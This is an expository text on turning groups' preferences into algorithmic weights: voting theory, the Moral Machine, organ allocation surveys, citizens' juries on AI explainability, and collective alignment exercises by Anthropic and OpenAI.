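Two of the three prefer U to S, two prefer S to W, and two prefer W to U. Whichever policy wins, a majority would rather have one of the others. If the organisers hold a vote between two policies and then put the winner against the third, the order decides the result. W wins if the first vote is U against S, U wins if it is S against W, and S wins if it is W against U. Each person's own ranking is consistent, so the cycle comes from combining them.

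Such cycles cannot occur when an odd number of people weigh just two goals in a weighted sum. For any two policies, everyone whose weight on one goal is above some threshold prefers one policy and everyone below it prefers the other, so the majority always agrees with the person with the median weight. In the pantry example, the three voters gave need weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, and the majority agreed with the staff member, who gave it 0.5. Cycles can occur with three or more goals.

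Arrow's theorem, published in 1951, concerns five conditions that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet together:

1. It accepts any rankings that people submit.
2. It always produces a complete group ranking, without cycles.
3. If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranking puts A above B.
4. The group's order of A and B depends only on how people rank those two.
5. No one person's ranking always prevails.

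Majority voting fails the second condition, and the Borda count fails the fourth. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with five options and two equally common rankings: x, u, v, y, w and y, w, x, u, v. With one ballot of each kind, x wins the Borda count by 6 points to y's 5. If u and v drop out, y wins by 3 points to 2, although everyone had ranked u and v below x. In a food donation service, the list of open pantries changes every day, so closing two pantries that nobody would have chosen could change where the van goes.

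Arrow's theorem shows that no voting rule based on rankings can have every desirable property. Some rules are still better than others, and a rule that can break one of the theorem's conditions may never do so with the rankings a particular group holds. The theorem doesn't apply to averaging weights or protecting the worse-off group, because these methods use the size of people's scores, but both have to assume that different people's scores are comparable.

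The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that voters can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking. It applies to any voting rule that picks a single winner without using chance, provided that at least three options could win and no one person always gets their way. Suppose that three people rank A, B, C and two rank B, A, C. Under the Borda count, A wins by 8 points to 7. If the two who prefer B falsely put A last, A drops to 6 points and B wins.

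This theorem does not imply that people usually lie, or that they would know how to. To gain by lying, the two voters who prefer B need a fair idea of how the others will vote, and if the other three respond by putting B last, A wins again. Rules that use chance can avoid the theorem's result, and so can rules for questions on which people's preferences have a simple enough structure.

### One model per voter

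Noothigattu and colleagues applied these ideas to the Moral Machine, a website where visitors chose which victims a driverless car should spare. Their system collects comparisons, fits a model to each visitor's answers, combines the models, and applies a voting rule when a dilemma arises. They used about 18.3 million comparisons from 1.3 million visitors and described each outcome by 23 features, including the number of victims of each type. A car could not run a million models in a split second, so the researchers averaged everyone's weights into one model beforehand. They intended the system only for cases that the law and better driving could not resolve.

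Once people's answers are combined into an average model, the Borda count and most other common voting rules provably accept the same winner. If option A has a higher score than option B in this model, any ranking with A above B is at least as likely as the same ranking with the two swapped. A rule will therefore favour A over B if it treats all the options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extends the result to other definitions of one option beating another, including majority preference. It also warns that a system should not let people gain by lying or by voting several times, a particular concern for an open website.

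This agreement between rules offers limited reassurance, because averaging removes the disagreement between people before the rules are applied. In the example with two groups, the average model scores X and Y at 5 and Z at 4, so a Borda count on that model ranks Z last. A Borda count that combines the two groups' separate rankings ties Z with X and Y.

Averaging the individual models made little difference to the Borda winner in the Moral Machine data. Noothigattu and colleagues found that the average model's choice matched the result of a Borda count on rankings sampled from the individual models in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten. But this comparison assumes the individual models are accurate, and each has 23 weights estimated from about 14 answers. Even in simulations with fewer features (20) and more answers per voter (30), the learned models produced the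 right group winner only 74.6% of the time. The researchers expect much of the noise to cancel out across visitors, which requires that the errors are not biased in one direction.

Averaging fitted weights can also give some people more influence than others, because in a random utility model people who answer consistently get larger weights. Suppose a consistent person has weights of 3 on need and 1 on closeness, and two erratic people each have 0.5 and 1. The averages are 1.33 and 1, so need comes first, although two of the three people put closeness first. Rescaling each person's weights to add up to 1 before averaging reverses the result, giving 0.47 for need and 0.53 for closeness. An analyst could easily decide whether to rescale without noticing that the decision affects the outcome.

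### Which rules tolerate errors

WeBuildAI had only 23 models and no need for split-second decisions, so its designers kept the models separate and counted each one's predicted ranking as a vote. Because the models sometimes mispredicted people's rankings, Kahng and colleagues looked for voting rules that would usually give the same result from the predicted rankings as from the true ones. They assumed that a model is more likely to swap two options that a person ranks close together than two that are far apart.

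"Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy" proves that if two options' true Borda scores are far enough apart, the chance that prediction errors reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. In the paper's simulations with 100 voters and 40 options, mistakes quickly became rarer as the gap widened. The paper also proves that no rule that follows pairwise majorities whenever they form a consistent order has this protection, even if the majorities are large.

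The following numbers are invented, but the pattern comes from their proof. Of 100 people ranking ten pantries, 55 put A first and B second, and 45 put B first and A last. Suppose the models swap A and B for 20% of the first group, because those people rank the two next to each other, and for nobody in the second. The models then predict that 44 people prefer A and 56 prefer B, so the majority winner changes from A to B. Under the Borda count, B wins with or without the errors; without them, it scores 845 to A's 495.

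The Borda count's result is stable here partly because it never matched the majority's preference. Under the Borda count, the 45 last places weigh heavily against A, whereas majority voting uses only the fact that 55 people prefer A to B. In *Balancing Democracy*, Nitzan and Nitzan describe this as a conflict between respecting majorities and recognising the strength of preferences. They estimate how far each rule departs from the principle it violates and conclude that majority voting does better. The Borda count is also a crude measure of how strongly a person prefers A to B, since it only counts how many options they place between the two.

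A different definition of robustness leads to a different rule. In *Modal Ranking*, Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah assume that there is a correct ranking by quality and that voters observe it with errors. They single out the rule that picks the most common ranking. That rule might suit a large crowd ranking a few items. With 23 people ranking hundreds of pantries, probably no two rankings would match, and a question about values may have no correct ranking.

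### How averaging treats minorities

Minorities can lose influence through averaging even when everyone answers honestly. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied a simple model with two groups, each of which has a single set of weights. Each set can be drawn as an arrow of length 1, and the angle θ between the arrows determines how often the groups disagree. At 90 degrees, for example, they disagree on half of all cases, provided the cases vary evenly in every direction. If the minority makes up a share α of the population, the average arrow lies at an angle δ from the majority's arrow, where

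tan δ = α sin θ / (1 − α + α cos θ)

The minority wins a share δ/θ of the disputed cases. The formula gives these results:

| Minority's share of the population | Disputes won if the groups disagree on a third of cases | If they disagree on half | If they disagree on five-sixths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 7% | 2% |
| 20% | 18% | 16% | 6% |
| 30% | 28% | 26% | 13% |
| 40% | 39% | 37% | 26% |

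The minority always wins less than its share, and the shortfall is largest when the groups disagree most, which is when a minority most needs protection. Averaging is still better for this minority than a separate majority vote on each case, because the minority would lose every vote. Feffer and colleagues argue that the problem would remain in real groups, whose members differ from one another.

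### Measuring disagreement before merging it

An organiser who knew that the participants formed two camps might choose a different rule or postpone combining their answers, but the totals from pairwise comparisons may not reveal the camps. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) compares two populations ranking options a, b and c. In the first, all six possible rankings are equally common. In the second, half the people rank them a, b, c and half rank them c, b, a. Every pairwise comparison splits 50–50 in both populations. If people instead pick their favourite of the three options, the first population divides equally among them, while in the second a and c get half each and b gets nothing.

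Ouaguenouni and colleagues also compare ways of measuring disagreement about a single option. Rank variance measures how much the option's place varies from person to person. To calculate divisiveness, analysts separate the people who prefer the option to a given rival from those who do not, and compare its Borda scores in the two groups. They then average the difference over all the rivals. With 15 options, the two measures can give very different impressions:

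| How people rank the option | Rank variance | Divisiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Every place is equally common | 18.7 | 5.3 |
| Half put it first and half put it last | 49 | 14 |
| 5% put it first and 95% put it last | 9.3 | 14 |

Rank variance is lowest in the last case, because nearly everyone agrees. Divisiveness is as high there as in an even split, so an organiser could use it to spot a small group with strongly different views. But divisiveness doesn't reflect the size of the group, so organisers should look at both measures.

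In general, neither measure can be computed from pairwise totals. Organisers who keep each person's answers can still look for opposing camps by comparing the models of different people. The totals would be enough if a single Plackett-Luce model, a common type of random utility model, described the whole population. An analyst who fits that model to everyone's pooled answers is therefore assuming that there are no opposing camps.

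### Strategic answers about donor organs

Some participants benefit directly from particular weights. Anagnostides and colleagues point out that small rural transplant centres gain when hearts can travel further, so they want distance to count for little, while large urban centres gain when hearts stay nearby. Centres may also disagree over which attributes to include. For example, a centre whose patients do well in the first year but less well later would prefer a score based on one-year rather than five-year survival.

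Suppose four small centres think distance should have 10% of the weight and six large ones think it should have 20%. The average is 16%. If the small centres all answer 0%, it falls to 12%. The large centres can then answer 33% and raise the average to about 20%, which is what they wanted. The small centres cannot lower it again because they cannot answer below 0%.

Feffer and colleagues proved a more general version of this result. Whatever weights the minority reports, the majority can report weights that bring the average to its true ones. If the two sides reach a point where neither can gain by changing its answer, the majority wins every dispute. Sometimes no such point exists and both sides keep adjusting. To work out what to report, each side must know a good deal about the other, which is more plausible for a few dozen transplant centres than for visitors to a website.

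Using the median instead of the average removes the incentive to exaggerate a single weight. In the example the median is 20%, and it stays there if the small centres answer 0%. If the large centres all answered 33%, the median would rise to 33%, which is more than they want, so they do best by answering honestly. But under this rule the small centres have no influence even when everyone is honest. Another rule is to draw one participant at random and use that person's weights. Participants again do best by answering honestly, and a minority with 30% of the participants has a 30% chance of having its weights used. Critics object that this leaves too much to chance, which is convincing for a national organ policy that will last for years, but weaker for food donations, where a new draw for each delivery would give every group about its fair share over time.

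Explanations may also reduce strategic answers. Kahng reports a hiring experiment in which online workers assessed one another's applications. The researchers described the ranking method in several ways, and workers behaved least strategically when the description explained the method's consequences. Organisers who use a median could likewise tell participants that exaggerating will not help them.

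### Two readings of 13.9%

Strategic answers are hard to recognise. In the heart survey, for example, past living donors received 13.9% of the weight. Respondents may sincerely have wanted to encourage donation, but Anagnostides and colleagues also point out that patients and families have an incentive to overstate the importance of whatever would improve their own chances.

A similar exercise by the American transplant network (OPTN) provides some evidence. OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Hearts Update, Summer 2024* (2024) reports the answers of 702 people who compared seven attributes using AHP. The table shows the weights each group gave to three of these attributes.

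| Group | People | Medical urgency | Prior living donor | Nearness to the donor hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients and caregivers | 138 | 37.5% | 13.8% | 3.6% |
| General public | 66 | 36.5% | 14.9% | 3.0% |
| Transplant hospital professionals | 396 | 37.2% | 13.8% | 2.9% |
| Organ procurement professionals | 90 | 37.9% | 14.2% | 2.8% |
| Laboratory professionals | 12 | 37.8% | 13.7% | 3.6% |

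The weight for living donors was somewhat higher than the committee in charge expected. Its members thought this might be because many responses came from patients and caregivers, who would want to encourage donation. But patients and caregivers gave exactly the same weight as hospital professionals, and the general public gave slightly more. If self-interest were the main cause, the groups should differ. Most respondents also had little to gain personally, since few heart patients can have donated an organ earlier in life. The figures therefore fit sincere answers better than self-interested ones, but they don't show whether people wanted to encourage future donors or repay past ones.

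The wording may also matter a great deal. In *Attitudes, knowledge, and preferences of the Israeli public*, 43.9% of respondents named the patient's registered-donor status as the least important criterion for allocating organs. Signing a donor card is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a kidney, so people could reward one and not the other without contradicting themselves.

The same table is less informative about the conflict over distance. Every group gave nearness very little weight, which is hard to reconcile with widespread exaggeration by large centres. Staff at small centres could have pushed the weight down, but OPTN sorted people by role, not by the size of their centre, so the table can't show whether they did. The committee suspected that nearness might need a higher weight to make allocation efficient.

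### Counting some groups more than others

Giving everyone an equal vote can be unfair when the stakes differ. Suppose a new delivery route would save 90 volunteers two minutes each but leave 10 families without their weekly food. An equal vote could go 90 to 10 for the new route. Giving the families' votes more weight would reflect how much they stand to lose. The families may also know more about the consequences and have fewer ways to avoid them, since a volunteer can stop driving more easily than a family can find food elsewhere.

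Giving extra votes to the people most affected also has problems. They have the strongest reason to slant their answers, and every group has some claim to be specially affected. Transplant surgeons carry out the policy, patients may die under it, and future patients cannot take part. Extra votes also do not help people who are absent, as pantry clients were from WeBuildAI.

Somebody has to set the group weights, and every candidate has a weakness. Organisers may favour the groups they work with. Participants can set the weights themselves, as they did in WeBuildAI, but the organisers still have to decide who takes part and how to combine the proposals. An outside body would have less stake in the result, though probably less knowledge of the service. Whoever sets the weights should do so before seeing the answers, because afterwards it is easy to find weights that produce a preferred result.

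In the heart exercise, how much each group counted hardly mattered, because the groups gave such similar answers. OPTN published overall weights adjusted for the mix of respondents, and these match a calculation that counts all five groups equally. Each laboratory professional therefore had 33 times the influence of a hospital professional. Yet the weight for living donors was 14.1% with the adjustment and would have been about 14.0% without it. In the example with policies X and Y, by contrast, raising one group's share from 50% to 51% breaks the tie in its favour.

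### What to publish beside the result

An announcement that the participants chose policy X leaves out most of what a reader would need to judge the decision. Suppose that the first group in the opening example has 60 people and the second has 40. The organisers could publish the following:

| What to report | In the example |
|---|---|
| Results by group | The first group scores X at 9 out of 10; the second scores it at 1 |
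| Sensitivity to the rule | X wins by averaging weights, by the Borda count and by majority vote; Z wins if the rule protects the worse-off group |
| Sensitivity to group weights | X wins by averaging only while the first group has more than half of the total weight |
| Size of the losing minority | 40 of the 100 people rank X last |
| Cost of the main alternative | Choosing Z would raise the second group's score by 3 points and lower the first group's by 5 |

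Analysts can also split the participants randomly in half and compute the result for each half. If the halves often choose different policies, the overall winner may depend on who happened to take part.

For an algorithm that makes thousands of decisions, organisers should also publish the share of disputed cases that each group wins. The same weights could leave a minority losing four disputes in ten or nearly all of them. Small groups need some protection, since publishing the answers of three employees could reveal what each of them said. Organisers could ask the members' permission or merge similar groups, but merging groups with opposite views would hide the disagreement that the figures should show.

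## Deliberation and options written by participants

A table of results by group can show 60 participants that the other 40 rank their favourite policy last, but not why. Discussion is meant to let participants explain their rankings and respond to each other.

Discussion can add options, such as a second stop for the van in the pantry example, but it can also change what people know or value. People who learn that pantry B has no refrigerator may switch to A because they now expect the food to spoil, even though they still weigh need against distance in the same way. A volunteer who hears a client describe walking an hour to the nearest shop may decide that a few more kilometres of driving matter less than they once did. Organisers should record which kind of change happened, so they know whether to add a fact to the data for every later delivery or adjust the weights.

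*Stakeholder Participation in AI* (2021) places ways of participating on a spectrum of intensity, from expressing a preference to deliberating or negotiating. Robertson and Salehi think that families who weight school factors would first need to discuss which factors to include. They also noticed that asking only for preferences can make people attached to their answers. Many parents in San Francisco had struggled to rank the schools, yet they staunchly defended the final list as the best reflection of their child's interests. This attachment makes trade-offs between families harder.

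### A citizens' jury on accuracy and explanation

A citizens' jury is a small cross-section of the public that meets for several days to hear witnesses, question them and reach a conclusion about a policy. Ned Crosby of the Jefferson Center in Minnesota devised the method in 1971. In early 2019, juries in Coventry and Manchester considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if this makes the decisions less accurate. van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, report the results. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, had commissioned the juries together with a patient safety research centre, because the government wanted guidance on explaining AI decisions. ICO's *Project explAIn* (2019) sets out the programme, which both juries followed:

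1. Advertisements drew 451 applicants. The organisers chose 18 for each city, matching the English population on age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment, and a national survey on attitudes to automated decisions. Each juror received £500 and £25 for expenses.
2. On the first two days, one expert explained the trade-off and another the law. A third argued for accuracy and a fourth for explanations.
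3. On the third and fourth days, jurors considered four scenarios. For each one they listed advantages and disadvantages in small groups, marked the most important, and voted anonymously for one of three systems, giving up to three reasons.
4. On the last day they answered general questions, such as whether an AI system should give the same kind of explanation as a human.

The Jefferson Center's *Citizens Juries Artificial Intelligence* lists the recruitment as random selection. That label overstates how random it was, because jurors were not drawn from the whole population and 32 of the 36 came through a job website.

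System A was 75% accurate and explained its reasoning in full. System B was 85% accurate and could show which factors mattered but not how. System C was 95% accurate and explained nothing.

| Scenario | Votes for A | Votes for B | Votes for C | Jurors who called an explanation very or fairly important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 | 10 |
| Matching donor kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 | 13 |
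| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 | 24 |
| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation instead of prosecution | 15 | 13 | 8 | 26 |

In medicine, jurors feared that a mistake could cost a life or waste a kidney, and thought that patients could do little with the reasons for a decision. One group compared a kidney match to a lottery win, where you only need to know that you won. A rejected job applicant or an offender can use an explanation to improve or to challenge the decision. Jurors also doubted that any job has a single best candidate, which makes accuracy less valuable in recruitment. No juror thought that every AI decision needs an explanation.

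In the kidney votes, 13 jurors called an explanation at least fairly important, but 33 chose the system that gives none, so at least 10 valued explanations and still gave them up for accuracy. Asking jurors only how important explanations were would not have revealed this trade-off.

For the offenders, the result could have depended on the voting rule. System A got the most votes, but jurors who chose C for its accuracy would presumably prefer B to A, and B would then win a head-to-head vote against A by 21 to 15. If A's supporters also prefer B to C, B would beat C by 28 to 8.

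The jurors received five days of information but had little influence over the question they were asked. Some experts consider the trade-off false, because there are ways to explain highly accurate systems. The ICO kept it to get a clear choice, and concedes that this may have led jurors to trust the accuracy figures too much. Separate juries organised by the Royal Society of Arts (RSA) proposed their own conditions, which they could not have expressed by voting between systems A, B and C. The RSA's *Public services need citizen engagement on AI* reports that jurors wanted human oversight of AI in police stop-and-search decisions and an outside body to audit its use in recruitment.

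The choice of witnesses may have widened the gap between medicine and the other scenarios. Jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and from a stroke support worker. In the other two cases they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems, but not from people subject to the systems' decisions. In later discussions with industry, some participants asked whether jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined being misdiagnosed. Choosing C minimises the chance of a misdiagnosis, but it leaves a misdiagnosed patient with no way to find out what went wrong.

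### Building models from past decisions

People can also discuss values by examining what their organisation has done. Zhang, Walker and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberating with AI*, tried this with master's admissions at an American public university. Seven faculty members and nine students took part in four online sessions of up to two and a half hours, with three to five people in each.

The researchers had records of 2,207 applicants, described by 18 features such as grades, test scores, work experience and whether the applicant's parents had been to university. Participants first saw a model that used all 18 features to predict past decisions. Each person then chose the features they thought should count. The group discussed everyone's choices on a shared online whiteboard and decided by majority whether to include each feature, with the facilitator breaking ties when time ran short.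 The software trained one model using the features on each person's list and another using the group's. Participants then compared the models' decisions on anonymous applicants with those of the real committees.

Some participants changed their minds. One student had valued awards in the abstract but found them irrelevant once she looked at actual applicants. Another had left out first-generation status and regretted it after seeing that the group's model did not penalise first-generation students. A faculty member concluded that past committees had overvalued the quantitative part of the GRE, a standardised admissions test. Participants also proposed ideas that the software's questions did not cover. Students suggested using a model to alert reviewers to their own biases, and wanted more outreach to people who would otherwise not apply and more funding for those who could not pay. Faculty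 members were more interested in tools to help overworked reviewers, such as summaries of applications.

However, participants could choose only which features counted, not how much weight each received. The software fitted the weights to past decisions, so a group that kept test scores also kept an estimate of the weight earlier committees had given them. Two students asked for a way to adjust the weights themselves. A faculty member wanted if-then rules, in which one feature's value would change the weight of another. For privacy reasons, the records also left out essays and recommendation letters, the only places where many of the qualities participants cared about most, such as a sense of purpose, would appear.

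Faculty and students met separately so that students would not have to argue with people who might later teach them. This probably made the students more candid, but neither group had to answer the other's reasons. Nearly all the students preferred a model that admitted some applicants whom past committees had rejected, to give people a chance. Faculty worried more about admitting someone who would fail. The two groups disagreed about how to weigh two kinds of mistake, which would have been a good subject for a joint session.

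Zhang and colleagues could not test whether the exercise improved admissions, because the university had little information on how its graduates fared and none on the applicants it had rejected. The study provides stronger evidence that models help people discuss a process than that these discussions change it.

### Letting participants write the options

In both of these projects, the organisers drew up the options or the list of features. In online statement voting, participants write the statements themselves. On Polis, an open-source platform, participants can submit short statements, and others mark them "agree", "disagree" or "pass". People can't reply to one another, which keeps arguments from dominating the discussion. The software groups participants who vote alike, then searches for statements that all the groups support.

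One of its measures multiplies the groups' rates of agreement (with a small correction for statements that have few votes). Suppose 60 people form one group and 40 another:

| Statement | First group agrees | Second group agrees | Overall support | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 57 of 60 | 4 of 40 | 61% | 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095 |
| Q | 36 of 60 | 24 of 40 | 60% | 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36 |

P has slightly more supporters, but Q ranks far above it. The measure stops a large group from outvoting a smaller one. The designers of WeBuildAI defined the groups beforehand, but this measure doesn't require that. However, it gives each group something close to a veto. A demand to end a practice that benefits one group will score badly, and a vague statement may do well because nobody objects to it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* says such tools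 reach many more people, but that separate statements and votes miss much of the reasoning behind them.

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used Polis to write a constitution for a language model, which is a list of principles the model is trained to follow. About 1,000 Americans contributed more than 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes. This averages fewer than 40 votes each, so a typical participant judged only a small part of the list. The researchers took the statements with broad support across groups, merged similar ones and reworded them as instructions for choosing between two answers. Roughly half of the result overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution, and it put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. Anthropic trained an experimental model on it but did not adopt the whole document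 for its products. In 2024 it added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude models.

### From rankings to rules at OpenAI

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company sought views on it from about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Participants saw between 5 and 20 requests to a chatbot, ranked four ready-made replies to each, and explained their choices. They did not read the Model Spec. A language model then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec and agreed with participants about 80% of the time. This figure may overstate how well the document itself captures participants' preferences. As OpenAI acknowledges, the ranking model had already learned from data on human preferences, so it might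 have agreed with people even where the text was vague.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed rules in two ways. In the first, a language model looked for patterns, drafted changes to the Model Spec and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a language model checked whether people's written explanations supported them. The researcher caught things the automated method missed, for example that participants would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, but a researcher can't read the answers of a million people.

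OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. According to a news summary, LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. It refused to allow more tailored political content, despite substantial support among participants, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. It also put off a change that would have allowed erotica for consenting adults.

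OpenAI's general argument for caution was that people had judged single replies without considering wider effects, such as mass political persuasion. This is a reasonable doubt about the answers, but it arises from the method OpenAI chose. A jury could have heard the argument about targeting and decided whether it was convincing. Instead, only the company's reviewers weighed it, and they did not take the final proposals back to participants.

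A second analysis, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026), covers another part of the same exercise, in which participants rated criteria for a good reply from −10 to 10 and could add their own. After cleaning, about 15,000 criteria remained for 986 requests. For a question about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, one criterion was that the model should consider a payment that prevents starvation but does not cover all of a person's bills, so that people still have a reason to work.

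Unlike statements on Polis, the criteria that participants wrote were rated only by the person who wrote them. To score a reply, the researchers multiplied each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that one person wrote and rated at 10 therefore counts as much as one that 16 people rated at 5 on average, since the fourth root of 16 is 2. This gives unusual ideas a chance, but it also lets a criterion strongly affect the score without evidence that anyone else agrees with it.

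The researchers also made a shorter version, with at most four compatible criteria per request, and they warn that it often reflects the dominant views. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some criteria called for Islamic context and others for no religious commentary unless the user asked. The short version includes neither. Leaving them out makes it easier to apply but removes the disagreement that a discussion would have started from.

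To test the criteria, Hitzig and colleagues asked 982 people to rank new replies to 140 of the requests. The scores predicted which of two replies a person would prefer a little over 60% of the time, and matched the crowd's combined ranking on about three-quarters of comparisons. Much of the error in predicting individual preferences probably reflects real differences between people. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the feedback methods the company is still investing in.

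### Revising the options and asking again

When people disagree, organisers could return to them with a new proposal. *Cyber-human social co-operating system* (Kato, Owa and colleagues, 2025) describes software designed for this. Participants rank several policies, mark which ones they could accept, and rate the factors that make up each policy. The software looks for a proposal within everyone's acceptable range, explores compromises, and creates a new option from the existing ones. Like a "neither" answer, marking acceptable policies supplies a reference point that a plain ranking lacks.

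Suppose three volunteers are deciding how much further they should drive to reach a poorer pantry. The first would accept up to 6 kilometres, the second between 4 and 10, and the third, who cares most about need, between 8 and 12. No distance suits all three. A limit of 7 kilometres is a natural compromise because it is only one kilometre outside the first and third ranges. A new option could be a limit of 10 kilometres with the organisation paying for fuel, which the first volunteer may accept if their objection was about money. To find out, the group has to ask why each person's range ends where it does.

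Kato and colleagues demonstrated their screens on simulated problems and left trials with real groups for later. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published large-scale experiments in *Science* with a related method, a system they called the Habermas Machine after the philosopher of deliberation. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several statements that the group might endorse, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The members then rank the leading drafts and criticise the winner, and the system writes new drafts in response.

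More than 5,000 people in the UK took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views tended to move closer together. The result may not apply to decisions about who gets a kidney, because endorsing a well-written statement is easier than accepting a policy that leaves you worse off.

### Whether discussion settles people's views

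People who change their minds in a discussion may have understood the question better, or they may have gone along with the group. Jurors in the British juries voted on each scenario only once, after hearing the evidence, so their votes can't be used to tell these apart. Before the juries met, 23 of the 36 jurors had said they were not very or not at all comfortable with fully automated decisions, even as the technology improved. At least 20 of those 23 later chose the unexplained system for matching kidneys. The two questions are too different for this to count as a change of mind, but the results suggest that people's general unease about automation is a poor predictor of what they will choose in a particular case.

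The survey in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* offers a rough comparison with the juries. People read short definitions, answered questions to check their understanding, and used a slider to trade accuracy against explanations. They put accuracy first. The juries did the same for medicine but not for offenders. Discussion may explain the difference, but so may the choice of cases or the restriction of jurors to three systems.

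Running the jury twice was a better test. Both juries heard the same evidence and voted similarly on three of the four scenarios. But on recruitment, Manchester split evenly, with six votes for each system, while 14 of Coventry's 18 jurors chose B. Splitting the 36 jurors' votes at random into two equal groups would produce a gap that large less than 2% of the time. With four scenarios, one such gap could still be luck. A persuasive comment early in the week could also have drawn a whole jury towards the middle option, which is a risk with any single jury when opinion is divided.

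Other evidence comes from deliberative polls, in which researchers question participants before and after discussion. In 2013 the political theorist Christian List and colleagues reported that people's rankings came closer after discussion to fitting along a single line, which for algorithms might run from the most accurate system to the most explainable. The effect was larger on less familiar issues. Discussion can therefore make a group's preferences easier to combine even if people disagree as much as before about which point on the line is best, because majority cycles can't occur when all the rankings fit such a line.

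None of these studies shows that an individual's preferences become more stable. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the same questions weeks later and compare people who had discussed them with people who had only read the briefing. The second group should also write down their reasons, because explaining a choice can itself change it, as happened in the kidney interviews. The evidence so far suggests that discussion often changes preferences and sometimes brings them closer together, but nobody knows how long the effect lasts for questions about an algorithm's weights.

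### Objections to deliberation

Deliberation is expensive for the number of people it reaches. The 36 British jurors received £18,900 in total, excluding the cost of witnesses, staff and venues. Paying 1,000 people at the same rate would cost £525,000. Results from 36 people are also imprecise. System A's 42% of the vote in the offender scenario has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, even if we treat the jurors as a random sample who voted independently. They had talked for days, so their votes probably contain less independent information than 36 survey answers. A jury is therefore a poor substitute for an opinion poll, but organisers can use a small group to find the reasons and draft the options, then put the options to a much larger group. Robertson and Salehi add that participation must not demand too much time or money from those taking part, which may mean shorter sessions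 and help with transport and childcare.

Confident or senior people can dominate the conversation. Zhang and colleagues had separated faculty from students for this reason but had not expected trouble among the faculty. One participant was hurt when a colleague argued for test scores, which she thought unfair to Indigenous applicants. She was so hurt that she looked away from the screen, and she told the researchers only afterwards. Another declined to use parts of the software because it made her feel stupid. The British juries used small groups and anonymous votes, which help people to vote as they wish. But an anonymous vote doesn't reveal an argument that someone was too uncomfortable to make. Private interviews during the session, which Zhang and colleagues also held, or written comments under pseudonyms are more likely to bring out such arguments.

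It is also hard to tell whether participants changed their views through insight or persuasion. For factual questions, researchers can use cases with a known answer. *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (2024) describes an experiment in which people discussed graduate applicants with an AI system, using cases hard enough that the system's predictions were right only about half the time. In a design like this, participants who simply defer to the system will often be wrong, and researchers can detect it. Weights have no known correct answer, but organisers can check whether participants can state the best argument against their new view, or whether a second group reaches the same result after hearing the witnesses in a different order. These checks matter more when a language model runs the discussion, because a slight slant in one model could push thousands of separate groups in the same direction.

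Finally, sponsors usually make the final decision, and they also shape the process that leads to it. The ICO chose the three systems before its juries met, and OpenAI selected the requests and the replies. The ICO had good reason to treat the jurors' votes as advice, because a regulator is accountable to the law and to Parliament, while the 36 jurors, recruited mostly through a job website, were not accountable to anyone. The juries did inform the guidance that it later wrote with the Alan Turing Institute. This justification is weaker for a company that consults the public about its own products, since the people it consults have no comparable way to hold it to account.

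## Putting the chosen values into force and revising them

Once an organisation has adopted a set of weights, it still has to find out what effects they have and decide who may change them. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which oversees the allocation of donor lungs in the United States, has had to do both. It consulted its community using AHP, put a weighted score into force in March 2023, and adjusted one of the scales six months later. In November 2025 its Board raised the weight on nearness to the donor in an emergency vote, although its lung committee had advised against any change.

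### From circles to a score

Lung allocation used to put distance first. Lease (2021), in *Changes in Lung Allocation*, describes the emergency action that, in November 2017, ended the practice of offering lungs first within the donor's local procurement area. Hospitals within 250 nautical miles (about 460 kilometres) of the donor then received the first offers, followed by those within 500, 1,000 and 1,500. Broadly, everyone inside one circle ranked ahead of anyone outside it, so a patient 240 nautical miles away could receive lungs before a much sicker one 260 nautical miles away.

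A weighted sum can imitate such a rule only if crossing one boundary subtracts at least as many points as a patient could gain on all the other factors together. With four boundaries, distance needs at least four times the combined weight of everything else, or at least 80% of the total. Few people would choose that figure if asked. In OPTN's later exercise on hearts, every group gave distance less than 4%.

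The composite allocation score replaced the circles. For each donor, a computer gives every compatible patient up to 100 points and ranks the patients by their totals. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) sets out the weights before and after the emergency change:

| Attribute | Weight from March 2023 | Weight from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survival for a year without a transplant (less is more urgent) | 25% | 23.61% |
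| Expected survival for five years after a transplant | 25% | 23.61% |
| Being under 18 | 20% | 18.89% |
| Having once donated an organ | 5% | 4.72% |
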